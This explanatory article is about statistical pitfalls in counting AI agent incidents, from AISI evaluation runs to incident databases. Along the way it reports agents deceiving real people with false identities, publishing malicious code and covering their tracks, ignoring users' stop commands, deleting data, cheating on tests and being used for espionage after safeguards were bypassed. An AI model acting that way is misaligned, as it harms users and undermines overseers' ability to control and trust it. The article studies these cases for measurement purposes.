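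The effective sample size of 3.9 applies to averages over actions, such as the share of unsanctioned actions that involved deceiving a person. It does not mean that agents misbehaved about four times. If the runs are independent of one another, an analyst could raise the effective sample size to ten by calculating the share within each run and then averaging over the ten runs, which gives every run the same weight.

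### Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by action and by run

Across all models, AISI's figures come to 0.16 actions per run, with 8.2 per cent of runs affected. The choice of unit matters more when comparing two models.

| Unit | Mythos 5 (43 runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol (35 runs) | Test | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 17 | 2 | Conditional binomial test | 0.0016 |
| Affected runs | 9 | 1 | Fisher's exact test | 0.017 |

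A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the two models had the same rate per run. The conditional binomial test treats all 19 actions as independent. Under equal rates, each action would have a 43 in 78 chance of belonging to Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 had 43 of the 78 runs. The p-value is the probability that 17 or more of the 19 actions would belong to Mythos 5, which is 0.0016, or about 1 in 630.

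Fisher's exact test fixes the number of affected runs at ten and assumes that chance alone determined which of the 78 runs were affected. Under that assumption, the probability that nine or more of the ten would be Mythos 5 runs is 0.017, or about 1 in 58. Both tests are one-sided, so they check only for a higher rate in Mythos 5. Someone who had no reason to expect a higher rate before seeing the data should use a two-sided test, which raises the Fisher probability to about 0.020.

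In both rows, the estimated rate for Mythos 5 is about seven times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the unit is actions or runs. But the evidence for a difference appears about eleven times weaker when the units are runs. It is still fairly good evidence, but the difference is much easier to attribute to chance.

### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call the mistake in the first row pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for the effect of a treatment when the treatments have no replicates, or when the replicates are not statistically independent. An ecologist who fertilises one pond and takes fifty water samples from it has only one treated pond. Hurlbert found the error in 27 per cent of the 176 experimental studies he surveyed, and in 48 per cent of those that used inferential statistics, which numbered 101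 according to Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*.

Hurlbert's 1993 retrospective on that paper, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, listed the three common forms as simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication. Treating the fifty samples from one pond as replicates is the simple form. The temporal form is measuring the same pond every week and treating the weeks as replicates, and treating successive actions in one long agent run as separate trials is similar. In the sacrificial form, the researcher has several real replicates but loses the replication by pooling their samples. Testing 17 actions against two does this, since the analyst could have used the runs as replicates.

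Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that worries about pseudoreplication come from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. One caution from this dispute is that observations close together in time or place aren't necessarily dependent. Two actions in one run could be unrelated, and then ρ would be near zero and the design effect near one. At AISI, though, the records contain other evidence of dependence, because they show one plan behind many of the actions and a leaked token that connected several runs.

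AI evaluators have been slow to adopt the correction. Miller judged that the error bars on reading tests in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models were probably too narrow, because they ignored the grouping of questions by passage. Two years later, *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, makes a similar criticism of the whole field. It argues that evaluators already have the statistics, in decades-old routines, but lack a standard tool suited to their data. It also warns that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

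Miller found that standard errors on DROP grew more than threefold after allowing for clusters of different questions about one passage. *evalci* cites this result for repeated sampling of the same item, which is a different kind of cluster and may have a different ρ. Similarly, repeated runs of one agent task and successive actions within one run are different kinds of cluster, so an estimate of ρ from one may be wrong for the other.

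### Runs can depend on each other too

Counting runs instead of actions solves only part of the problem, because Fisher's test treats the 78 runs as independent and some of them were not. According to Chaos Labs, once GPT-5.6 Sol had the token that Mythos 5 had leaked, it registered with outside network services and exposed a malicious server from its test machine. AISI found unsanctioned actions in only one GPT-5.6 Sol run, almost certainly this one, and those actions may have happened because Mythos 5 leaked the token.

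If GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed within its instructions without the token, the fairer comparison is nine of 43 runs against none of 35. Fisher's one-sided p-value then falls from 0.017 to 0.003, which is stronger evidence of a difference. But agents in other runs also found the token. If, as an illustration, five of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of what earlier runs had left behind, the comparison would be four of 43 against none of 35. The p-value would then be 0.087, which many researchers would not treat as evidence of a difference. Choosing between these figures would require AISI's records of which runs used which artefacts, and when.

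The faulty prompts further complicate the comparison because AISI's post does not break them down by model. If Mythos 5 received more of them, part of its higher rate would be due to the prompts.

More runs of the same tasks also reduce uncertainty only up to a point. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. In his worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from easy to hard, having a model answer each question many times can remove at most two thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. AISI's agents made 122 attempts in total at two cyber ranges, which provides a lot of evidence about those ranges but a sample of only two tasks for conclusions about cyber tests in general.

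Hyrax extrapolates the 8 per cent rate to coding agents that do dozens of tasks a day inside companies. Those agents work on different tasks, usually with the developers' filters switched on. AISI warned that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

### Why clustered totals jump about

Dependence also affects comparisons over time. Analysts often treat a count of rare events as a Poisson variable, which is appropriate when events occur independently at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count of 19 has a standard deviation of about √19, or 4.4. Counts of clustered events vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion.

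A compound Poisson model describes how it happens. Clusters, such as affected runs, arrive independently at an average of λ per period, and each contains a random number of actions, M. The variance of the total has two parts:

variance of the total = λ × Var(M) + λ × E[M]² = λ × E[M²]

E stands for the average. The term with Var(M) comes from differences in cluster size, and the other term comes from chance variation in the number of clusters. Since the mean of the total is λ × E[M], the ratio of variance to mean is E[M²]/E[M]. If every cluster contains one action, the ratio is 1 and the total is an ordinary Poisson count. With the hypothetical sizes of 9, 2 and eight 1s, the ratio is 93/19, or 4.9, and the standard deviation of the total is 9.6, more than double that of a Poisson count with the same mean.

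Suppose AISI repeated the exercise with another 122 runs to see whether unsanctioned actions had become more common. If the actions were independent, a rise from 19 to 34 would be enough for significance at the 5 per cent level on a two-sided test. With the clustered variance, the total would have to reach about 57. If AISI counted affected runs instead, a rise from 10 to 21 would be enough. (All three thresholds use a normal approximation, which is rough for counts this small.) Counting affected runs is better for detecting a trend here, because a run with many unsanctioned actions still counts only once.

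This problem is even worse for totals across developers. If each OpenAI agent counts as one run, about 700 runs took part in the Hugging Face attack. Another ten were affected at AISI and six in the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed, for a total of roughly 716 affected runs. Treating each incident as a cluster with ρ = 1 gives an effective sample size of about 1.05. A chart of affected runs per month for the summer of 2026 would therefore show little besides the Hugging Face attack.

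The compound model may still understate the variation, because it treats the clusters as independent of each other. If agents in one run leave accounts and credentials that lead agents in later runs into the same activity, a period with one affected run is more likely to have several.

### Dependent actions are still real actions

Dependence between actions does not reduce the harm they cause. The effective sample size measures how much a set of actions reveals about a wider rate or average, not how many people an agent deceived or how many machines it reached. When Anthropic's model published one malicious package and 15 systems ran it, the 15 events were highly dependent because they had a single cause. Each system still ran the package, and its owner still had to find out what the package had done. Similarly, the messages in AISI's central run still reached two real maintainers, even if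 only because of one mistaken search.

Even when repeated attempts follow from one plan, each extra message or false account gives the agent another chance to succeed. If the attempts all depend on the same weakness, each adds a smaller chance than an independent attempt would. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Clustering can also make a given number of actions harder to deal with. Two systems might each average 19 harmful actions a year, with one producing them singly and the other in bursts. The second will have more quiet months, but during a burst, responders may have to contain many actions at once.

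## What goes wrong when the total is too high or too low?

Counting actions or documents from one episode as separate incidents makes the total too high, and merging events that readers need to see separately makes it too low. Either error can mislead people about whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous and which developers have the most trouble with them.

### From 19 actions to "the incidents"

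AISI warned readers that the 19 actions it reported were not separate incidents. But the figure appears near the top of its post, and the warning comes much later, after passages on the test's design and how staff discovered the problem. A journalist who read only the opening paragraphs would have seen the number but missed the warning.

Most of the coverage still used the right unit. Scientific American reported 19 actions in 10 runs and noted that both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so readers can see that the actions came in groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* also reported "19 such actions" and referred to "the incident" in the singular, and Information Security Buzz wrote of "a security incident". CyberScoop gave the number of affected runs. Cyber Daily quoted AISI's opening passage, which mentions a single evaluation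 and 19 actions but comes before the warning about clustering.

eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) changes its unit of counting partway through. The headline refers to "actions", the next paragraph to "19 instances of unsanctioned behavior", and the one after that to "the incidents", which it attributes to AISI. Anyone reading quickly would conclude that AISI had reported 19 incidents, when it had declared one.

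This slip would distort a comparison between organisations. If an analyst added 19 incidents at AISI to Anthropic's four and the one at Hugging Face, AISI would account for 79 per cent of the 24, mainly because it had listed its agents' actions one by one. If the analyst used each organisation's own count of incidents, AISI would account for one of six.

An inflated total can also damage the credibility of the evidence behind it. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had asked whether the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new tools. A sceptic who reads about 19 incidents and then finds that AISI declared one and found no real-world harm has a reason to dismiss the whole affair. AISI's account of the attack on the open-source project would then lose credibility because someone else miscounted.

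### Reports counted as incidents

The incident numbers in the AI Incident Database's recent batches are consecutive, so the highest one is close to the total number of incidents. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, gave the highest number at the end of January in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) and continued the series in spring and summer roundups. These figures can be checked against the report totals that Sean McGregor, who leads the organisation behind the database, gave in *Funding the AIID* (2026) and *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of slides from May.

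| Date in 2026 | Highest incident number | Reports | Reports per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | 1361 | Over 5,000 | About 3.7 |
| End of April (reports: mid-May) | 1470 | 6,173 | About 4.2 |
| End of July | 1618 | – | – |

Globaia's *Already Happening*, an online catalogue of AI harms, compares its own 147 entries with two larger collections. It lists the OECD's monitor at over 14,000 entries and the AI Incident Database at over 5,000. The 5,000 figure fits the database's number of reports, which is about three times its number of incidents. It is not comparable with the OECD figure, because the OECD counts events, each of which may have several news articles. By September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,629 "incidents & hazards".

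The database's own wording makes the mistake easy to make. Under the question "What is an Incident?", the AI Incident Database describes an initial set of "more than 1,000 incident reports". Its examples are an autonomous car killing a pedestrian, a trading algorithm causing a market crash and a facial recognition system causing a wrongful arrest. These are all incidents, so a newcomer could reasonably assume that "incident report" means the same thing as "incident".

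The unit can also change partway through a trend. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that "reports of AI-related incidents" rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that "incidents" in the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. These figures form a single trend only if they use the same unit. If the earlier figure does count reports, part of the rise could be newspapers writing more articles about each incident.

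The reverse mistake, calling incidents "reports", makes a total look smaller. HaystackID (2026), a company that handles electronic evidence, wrote that the OECD's monitor reached "435 reports" in January 2026, but 435 was the number of incidents. A reader who knows that one incident can have many articles would wrongly infer that there were far fewer than 435 incidents.

### Yearly totals in the AI Index

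The most convenient source for a trend is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI statistics. It gives 362 incidents in 2025, up about 55 per cent from 233 in 2024, and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The figures come from the AI Incident Database and count incidents rather than reports, so they avoid the confusion described above.

The total for a past year keeps changing as editors find older cases. A footnote in the Index warns about this, as does Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). In Atherton's summer roundup, at least 37 of the 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026 date from 2025, and at least four date from 2024. If the Index took its figures before those additions, as seems likely, the total for 2025 has since grown by about a tenth.

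Using newer figures for one year and older ones for another would distort the trend. The Index seems to avoid this, perhaps by accident. According to the consultancy RockCyber (2026), the 2025 edition also gave 233 for 2024, so both totals in the latest comparison are early counts. The comparison is fair if editors find and add incidents at the same speed every year, but they may not. They added 108 incidents in the quarter to January 2026, then 109 and 148 in the next two quarters.

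The count also depends on what the editors search for. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated media around an election there and then searched back through the local press. The search improved the record, since few people outside the country would have seen those cases. But a chart by country would make it look as if AI harm in Kosovo had suddenly risen, and Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often incidents happen.

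Even a complete count cannot show whether AI is becoming safer without a measure of exposure. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile while companies put many more of them on the road. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But the volume of AI news measures what journalists write about, and a large increase in articles on AI investment would lower the share without making any system safer.

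In a survey in the same edition of the AI Index, conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent. The survey used the OECD definition, under which a "series of events" can be one incident. Affected organisations may therefore have had more trouble in 2025, or their staff may have started to split the same kind of trouble into more incidents. Splitting affects the 8 per cent figure less, because each organisation is counted once however many incidents it reports.

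### The 698 scheming-related incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, took much more care over duplicates. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. Their wider category of "scheming-related" behaviour includes disobedience without concealment, such as an agent deleting files after its user had forbidden it.

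The researchers searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that contained screenshots or shared conversations. One language model removed irrelevant posts and another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. Posts that scored at least 5 went through three rounds of grouping.

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search of X | 3,391,950 posts |
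| First screening | 183,420 posts |
| Score of 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Grouping by similar wording | 809 groups |
| Merging by product, type of action and date | 690 groups |
| Review of groups with three or more posts | 698 incidents |

More than half of the duplicates that the researchers removed came from one episode. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, while ignoring her repeated commands to stop. The data contained 112 posts about this episode, and merging them into one incident removed 111 of the 197 duplicates.

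Counting each post as a separate incident would also have exaggerated the trend. The study found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Atherton's list dates the email episode to 23 February, so the posts about it fall in the last period. If the researchers had left those posts unmerged and changed nothing else, the last period would have had 430 incidents, a 6.6-fold rise. That one episode would have added 111 incidents, more than the study found in the whole first period.

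The grouping was less reliable for five posts about Replit, a coding service. The automated merging had put them into one group, but the review split them into five incidents, partly because they covered 93 days. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, however, describe one post as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, and another as a follow-up to a wiped codebase, also listed. A third is a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. The five posts probably contain two or three distinct incidents.

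The original database deletion may fall outside the study period. It appears to be the one reported in a July 2025 news article that the study cites, three months before the data begin. The post about it dates from October, so counting incidents by posting date can assign them to a later month than the one in which they happened.

In another group, the researchers kept 11 posts spanning 90 days as one incident, in which Claude deleted a user's home directory. Yet their written criteria treat a span of more than 60 days as a sign of different incidents. The decision may well be right, since a striking story can circulate for months, but someone applying the criteria literally would have split the group. The appendix also lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for what it calls manual review, so a person may not have made all of these decisions.

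These errors are small compared with the total of 698, although nobody reviewed the groups of two. The scoring threshold has a far larger effect. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which the researchers define as clear evidence with some weakness, such as a partial record or a minor action. Raising the threshold to 6 would reduce the total to 182.

The number of well-documented posts does seem to have risen. The increase remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for general discussion of scheming and for the extra variability of daily counts. The cause is much less certain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in the models' behaviour and changes in what people post as possible explanations. They had no figure for how often people used agents, so they could not calculate the rate of misbehaviour per use.

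Some accounts of the study missed these distinctions. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Government-Backed Study Finds AI Agents Ignoring Instructions at Five Times the Rate* (2026) presented an increase in incidents as a higher rate of disobedience, although wider use of agents alone could have caused the increase. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* (2026) stated that "reports" rose 4.9-fold, but the study found that incidents rose 4.9-fold and reports rose 1.7-fold.

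### What a total of one leaves out

Merging too much is harder to notice than splitting too much, because people seldom question a low total. Globaia lists the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, which is a reasonable count of a joint operation. About 700 agents took part, but the count would also be one if a single agent had broken in and the rest had refused to help. According to Globaia's summary of the METR and Redwood Research review, reviewers of roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. A total of one therefore doesn't show that hundreds of agents had an opportunity to raise the alarm.

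People can miss repeated opportunities too. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, but its security team noticed them only on 28 July. AISI explained that general monitoring had picked up the unusual traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. If the security team had caught an agent's first message within a minute, that would also have counted as one incident, even though an evaluator would need to learn from the difference between the two cases.

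A count of incidents also leaves out the number of victims. Atherton's summer list has one entry for a humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy at a demonstration, and one for Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. It also has one entry for more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, and one for a scam network that used 15,500 web domains. Each can correctly count as one incident, but the total does not measure harm.

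Merging can also hide a recurring fault. In the study of posts on X, the automated stages grouped together six posts about Claude deleting data, which different users had written between December and March. One user lost a database during a change to its structure, another lost a downloads folder, and a third ran a bookmark-cleaning script that removed about ten times as many items as intended. The review correctly separated the posts. If it had not, the record would have shown one accident, which a developer might blame on an unusual set-up or a careless user. Six similar accidents in 67 days are a much better reason to add a confirmation step before any deletion.

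All six deletions could have the same underlying cause, so there may be fewer faults to repair than incidents, as with the breaches in Irregular's tests.

### Who gains from splitting, and who from merging

Companies that sell protection against rogue agents benefit from a high total, as do campaigners who want stricter rules and researchers who want money to monitor the problem. That does not mean any of them cheat. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend more investment in the kind of monitoring they invented, yet their grouping reduced their total by 22 per cent.

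Developers and evaluators usually benefit from merging related actions into one incident, because one misconfiguration sounds much less alarming than a string of break-ins. Irregular insisted that several laboratories had experienced the same issue, which fits that interest but may also be accurate. But if the commentators who suspected a stunt were right, a developer might welcome a high total because it advertises how powerful its models are.

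The best evidence on these incentives comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. In June 2026 the catalogue had 44 incidents, which METR had collected in three different ways:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of models' abilities.
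- 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. It included every individual incident that the documents described in enough detail.
- 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR chose the 18 from more than 100 solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating, picking the most interesting ones after what it calls a "quick and ad-hoc review". If it had included them all, the catalogue would have had more than 126 entries, and about four fifths of them would have come from METR's tests instead of two fifths. METR's selection was a sensible way to choose examples, and METR is open about it, but the resulting total of 44 is not a reliable measure of how often agents misbehave. The 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception (57 per cent of the catalogue) are not a reliable measure either, because METR may have found deceptive cases more interesting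 and selected more of them.

Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are its reports on new models, three came from an OpenAI blog post, and none came from other developers. A ranking based on these figures would make Anthropic look seven times as bad as OpenAI and give every other developer a perfect record. A better explanation for much of the gap is that Anthropic described more of its incidents in detail. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

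The way incidents are counted can discourage detailed disclosure. In an invented case, two developers each find 20 episodes in which an agent deceived its user. One publishes a paragraph about each episode, and the other writes that deception occurred "in rare cases". Under METR's rule for public documents, the first developer adds 20 incidents to the catalogue and the second adds none. If journalists or customers then rank developers by the total, the first has a reason to write less next time. It could replace the 20 paragraphs with one without lying.

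Legal risk has the same effect. McGregor argues that companies need accident records to make better products, but that collecting them is "politically challenging" because they also bear on product liability. He thinks security data are commercially simpler, because companies already collaborate on security. He also points out that governments use a lot of AI and so have their own interest in recording its failures.

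Developers have become less open by one measure. The AI Index reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what AI companies disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. There is no evidence that fear of incident totals caused the fall, and much of the score covers other matters, such as training data. But the fall means that differences in disclosure are large enough to hide real differences in incidents between developers.

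METR's catalogue includes two anonymous incidents, which companies were willing to share when their names would not appear. A collector might therefore learn more by describing incidents separately from any ranking of developers, though customers can't use anonymous incidents to choose between products. A collector who does publish names could at least show where each developer's incidents came from, as METR did, so that readers can tell a candid developer from a badly behaved one.

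### The case for counting every action

There are good arguments for counting actions, even when they all follow from one plan. The agent could have refused each action, and a safeguard or a person could have stopped it. An investigator who wants to know how well safeguards work needs to examine each action separately, because safeguards can succeed and fail several times within a single incident.

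In AISI's case, some actions were stopped or detected and others went unnoticed. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public became suspicious of it and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI's staff did not notice when agents created false identities and sent messages to real people. An alarm went off only later, when an agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and it will have to check that monitoring against individual actions to find out whether it works.

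The number of actions also affects the risk. Suppose a monitor blocks 90 per cent of harmful actions, and each outcome is independent. If an agent tries seven harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. With 19 attempts, it is about 86 per cent. The figures would differ if the attempts were connected, but the investigator would still need to know how many there were.

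Later actions can also be evidence of something new. After someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. An agent that nobody challenged would not have provided this evidence of how it responds to a challenge. Similarly, the agent that went through Summer Yue's inbox ignored several commands to stop. Recording only one incident would leave out how many times the most basic safeguard, a direct order from the user, had failed.

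All of this justifies publishing the number of actions, but not calling them incidents. An investigator can study the safeguards just as well from "19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs" as from "19 incidents". From the first description, other readers can also see that they should not add the 19 to Anthropic's four, or treat them as 19 separate failures in a chart of incidents per year.

To calculate how often agents refuse or safeguards succeed, the investigator also has to count the harmful actions that did not happen. METR notes that besides its 100 or more cheating solutions there were probably other attempts that failed, which are missing from the figure. A monitor that blocked 100 harmful actions and missed 19 would have stopped 84 per cent of them, while a monitor that missed 19 and blocked none would have stopped 0 per cent. A list of completed actions would show 19 for both.

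## How do AI incident databases decide what belongs to one incident?

Journalists and researchers take many of their incident totals from two public collections. At the AI Incident Database, human editors read each source and use a written guide to decide which incident record it belongs to. At the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, software sorts each day's news into incidents with the help of language models. The two collections therefore have different totals for the same agent incidents of summer 2026.

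### The face-recognition checkpoint

The database's method for repeated failures goes back to a hypothetical case in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). The paper reported that the database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, but the editors had not yet recorded an incident because they were waiting for a known case in which the system misidentified a Palestinian. McGregor and colleagues asked what they should do if somebody reported every misidentification. Each would be a separate harmful event, but editors index and classify incidents by hand, and the number from a busy checkpoint would soon overwhelm them.

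McGregor and colleagues proposed the term "variant" for an incident that has the same causes as a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same AI system. Every later misidentification at the checkpoint would be a variant of the first. They expected the idea to be useful for text and image generators too, since these can produce thousands of similar incidents that nobody reports.

They also proposed a numbering scheme. If the first misidentification were incident 900, the next two would be 900.1 and 900.2, with a prefix to show which database had issued the number. After 500 misidentifications, the database would have one incident number with 499 variants under it. The number of incidents could then be reported as either 1 or 500, because a variant is by definition an incident but does not get its own whole number.

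Variants were also meant to preserve detail. In a blog post about the paper, McGregor and colleagues explained that they wanted large collections of the inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use in safety tests. For testing, 500 examples are much more useful than one, even if all have the same cause.

### From a report to a record

Version 2 of the editors' guide, which Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026, begins with the rule that many reports can belong to one incident. A second newspaper's article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response does not create a new incident. In their example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later announces an investigation, and the announcement goes under the existing incident.

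The AI Incident Database's record of the malicious package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 published illustrates the rule. The incident had four reports in mid-August 2026 and later had 16, but it was still counted as one incident.

Atherton and McGregor ask editors to add a report to an existing record only if it contributes something, such as new facts or an official response, so the number of reports does not fully measure press coverage either. The study of scheming found 112 posts on X about the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, but the database has one report on the case.

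When a new source arrives, an editor works through five steps:

1. Search the existing records, including likely synonyms and the pages for the people and organisations involved.
2. If the source mainly adds information about a known event, attach it to that incident.
3. If it describes a distinct event with the same system, substantially similar causes and similar harm, consider a variant.
4. If the actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm are meaningfully different, create a new incident and link it to related ones where this helps.
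5. If there is no qualifying event, file the source as an issue (a hazard that has not yet led to a known incident) or leave it out.

An editor who cannot tell whether two sources describe the same event should keep the report and ask for a review instead of guessing.

The three tests for a variant are slightly looser than in 2022. The original definition required "the same causative factors", but Atherton and McGregor require only substantially similar ones. This is sensible, because editors working from press reports can rarely prove that two failures had identical causes, but it leaves more to their judgement. The requirement that both failures involve the same system is also less strict than it sounds. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change greatly while keeping its name, so two failures of "the same" chatbot two years apart may involve different models.

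Atherton and McGregor recommend a related-incident link instead if an editor does not know which system was involved or if the mechanism differs substantially. Such a link can connect events that share an actor, mechanism, campaign, lawsuit or response, and it does not imply a common cause.

Even when an event meets all three tests, editors may still create a new incident if recording the event as a variant would hide distinct people, places or consequences. They seem to have done so with two incidents on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in a founder's home directory. In the other, it deleted a software engineer's production database. The harms are similar, but it is harder to judge whether the causes were similar enough for one to count as a variant of the other.

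By contrast, the AI Incident Database has a single record that mentions all four Claude Opus 4.7 runs that broke into one company. An editor could have recorded one incident and three variants, because each run had the same model, mistaken target and kind of harm. A single record is reasonable when the victim is the same and the evidence comes from one disclosure, but the number of runs then appears only in the description.

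### Campaigns and constituent events

Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated campaign to count as one incident when the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They usually prefer separate incidents when different victims, dates, countries or mechanisms are independently documented and useful to people searching the records. They also treat different operators, targets, periods or chains of events as reasons to separate two influence campaigns.

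The espionage campaign known as GTG-1002, after Anthropic's name for the group behind it, has one record in the AI Incident Database. According to the database, a group with reported links to the Chinese state got around the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to automate 80 to 90 per cent of its intrusions. The campaign had roughly 30 targets, but the database's summary does not state how many of the intrusions succeeded, so this is not a count of victims. The incident has 34 reports, which is close to the number of targets only by coincidence, since most of the reports could be articles about the campaign as a whole.

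Counting this as one incident fits the rule, since one operator used one set of tools. The database treats other attackers similarly, with a single record for a ransomware operator who reportedly used the coding tool Cursor against multiple organisations.

The guide also permits separate records for a campaign and for an event within it. If one of GTG-1002's targets published a detailed account of how it was breached, an editor could create a second incident record for that breach and keep the first for the campaign. Atherton and McGregor consider this appropriate when the smaller event has its own useful date, victim, location, mechanism, consequence or response. The same report can support both records.

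They also warn editors not to create constituent incidents "merely to multiply records for every post, image, transaction, or target". Each smaller event must be independently documentable and worth finding. This prevents the worst inflation of incident counts. For example, Anthropic's internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, and one record per target would have added several times as many records as the entire database holds.

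But keeping records of both campaigns and individual break-ins can cause double counting. Suppose an attacker hits 30 companies and two of them publish enough detail for their own records. The database would then list three incidents, the campaign and two break-ins that were part of it. That total doesn't match the number of campaigns (one), targets (30) or well-documented break-ins (two). Adding up the reports for each record would make the double counting worse, because an article that supports all three records would count three times.

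A researcher can't easily subtract the overlap between records. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to make the boundaries explicit and to link the records as related incidents, but editors also use that type of link for separate events that merely share an actor or a lawsuit, so a researcher can't tell from the link alone whether one record contains the other. A field for "part of incident X" would solve this. Until there is one, the researcher has to read the descriptions.

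Keeping both levels causes a problem only when someone adds up the records. It is still better for anyone looking up a case. For example, a hospital that wants to learn from a break-in at another hospital would have trouble finding it inside a record about a worldwide campaign.

Another weakness of the rule is that it relies on how "the source presents" an operation. Elsewhere in the guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors never to let a source's headline or rhetoric set an incident's boundary without independent review. But a company can describe the same activity as one campaign or as several break-ins, and an editor who has only the company's account has little basis for overruling it.

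An older record shows that the source document can affect which events are grouped together. It combines extortion campaigns, employment schemes by North Korean IT workers and ransomware sales into one incident, all drawn from an Anthropic report on the misuse of its models. The AI Incident Database lists cybercriminals, ransomware sellers and North Korean operatives as separate deployers of the system. These groups had different aims, so an editor following Version 2 of the guide would probably create at least three incidents. The record was probably created long before Version 2, because its number is lower than that of the GTG-1002 record, which is dated November 2025.

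### Totals for a company are not safety rates

Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and clearly explain what the database misses. They expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language stories to be overrepresented. Harm inside private organisations or in routine administration is more likely to go unrecorded.

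The database has a page for each company, listing the incidents in which it was a developer, deployer or victim. Atherton and McGregor point out that a company's high total may reflect a broad range of products or the way editors have applied labels. When editors merge two spellings of a company's name, its total can rise overnight without any new incident. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to note the date they took their figures.

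The record of the AISI incident lists agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the incident belongs in both developers' totals. Adding those totals together counts it twice.

### How the OECD's software groups the news

The OECD's monitor starts from news articles rather than events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an outside service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. The monitor receives only the clusters related to AI.

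OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then removes clusters that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and the larger GPT-4o checks the rest. The models also classify each article separately, and the cluster gets the most common label. A cluster that looks like an incident is therefore labeled a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. This means that whether an event counts as an incident can depend on which newspapers covered it and how they wrote about it.

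The software next looks for clusters that belong together. It converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares these lists by cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists point in the same direction. It selects the ten closest existing entries, then uses another OpenAI model, o3-mini, to check whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If there is no match, the software creates a new incident or hazard.

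This method may merge separate incidents if their summaries are nearly identical, for example two attacks by different models on different companies. It may also split one incident if articles about it have very different summaries, for example when one describes the hacking and another describes a hearing in parliament.

The OECD monitor's software collects articles for up to four days after an event, which covers the peak of the news. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Lawsuits, investigations and safety reviews usually come much later than four days, so the monitor is likely to count them as new incidents, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors attach them to the existing incident.

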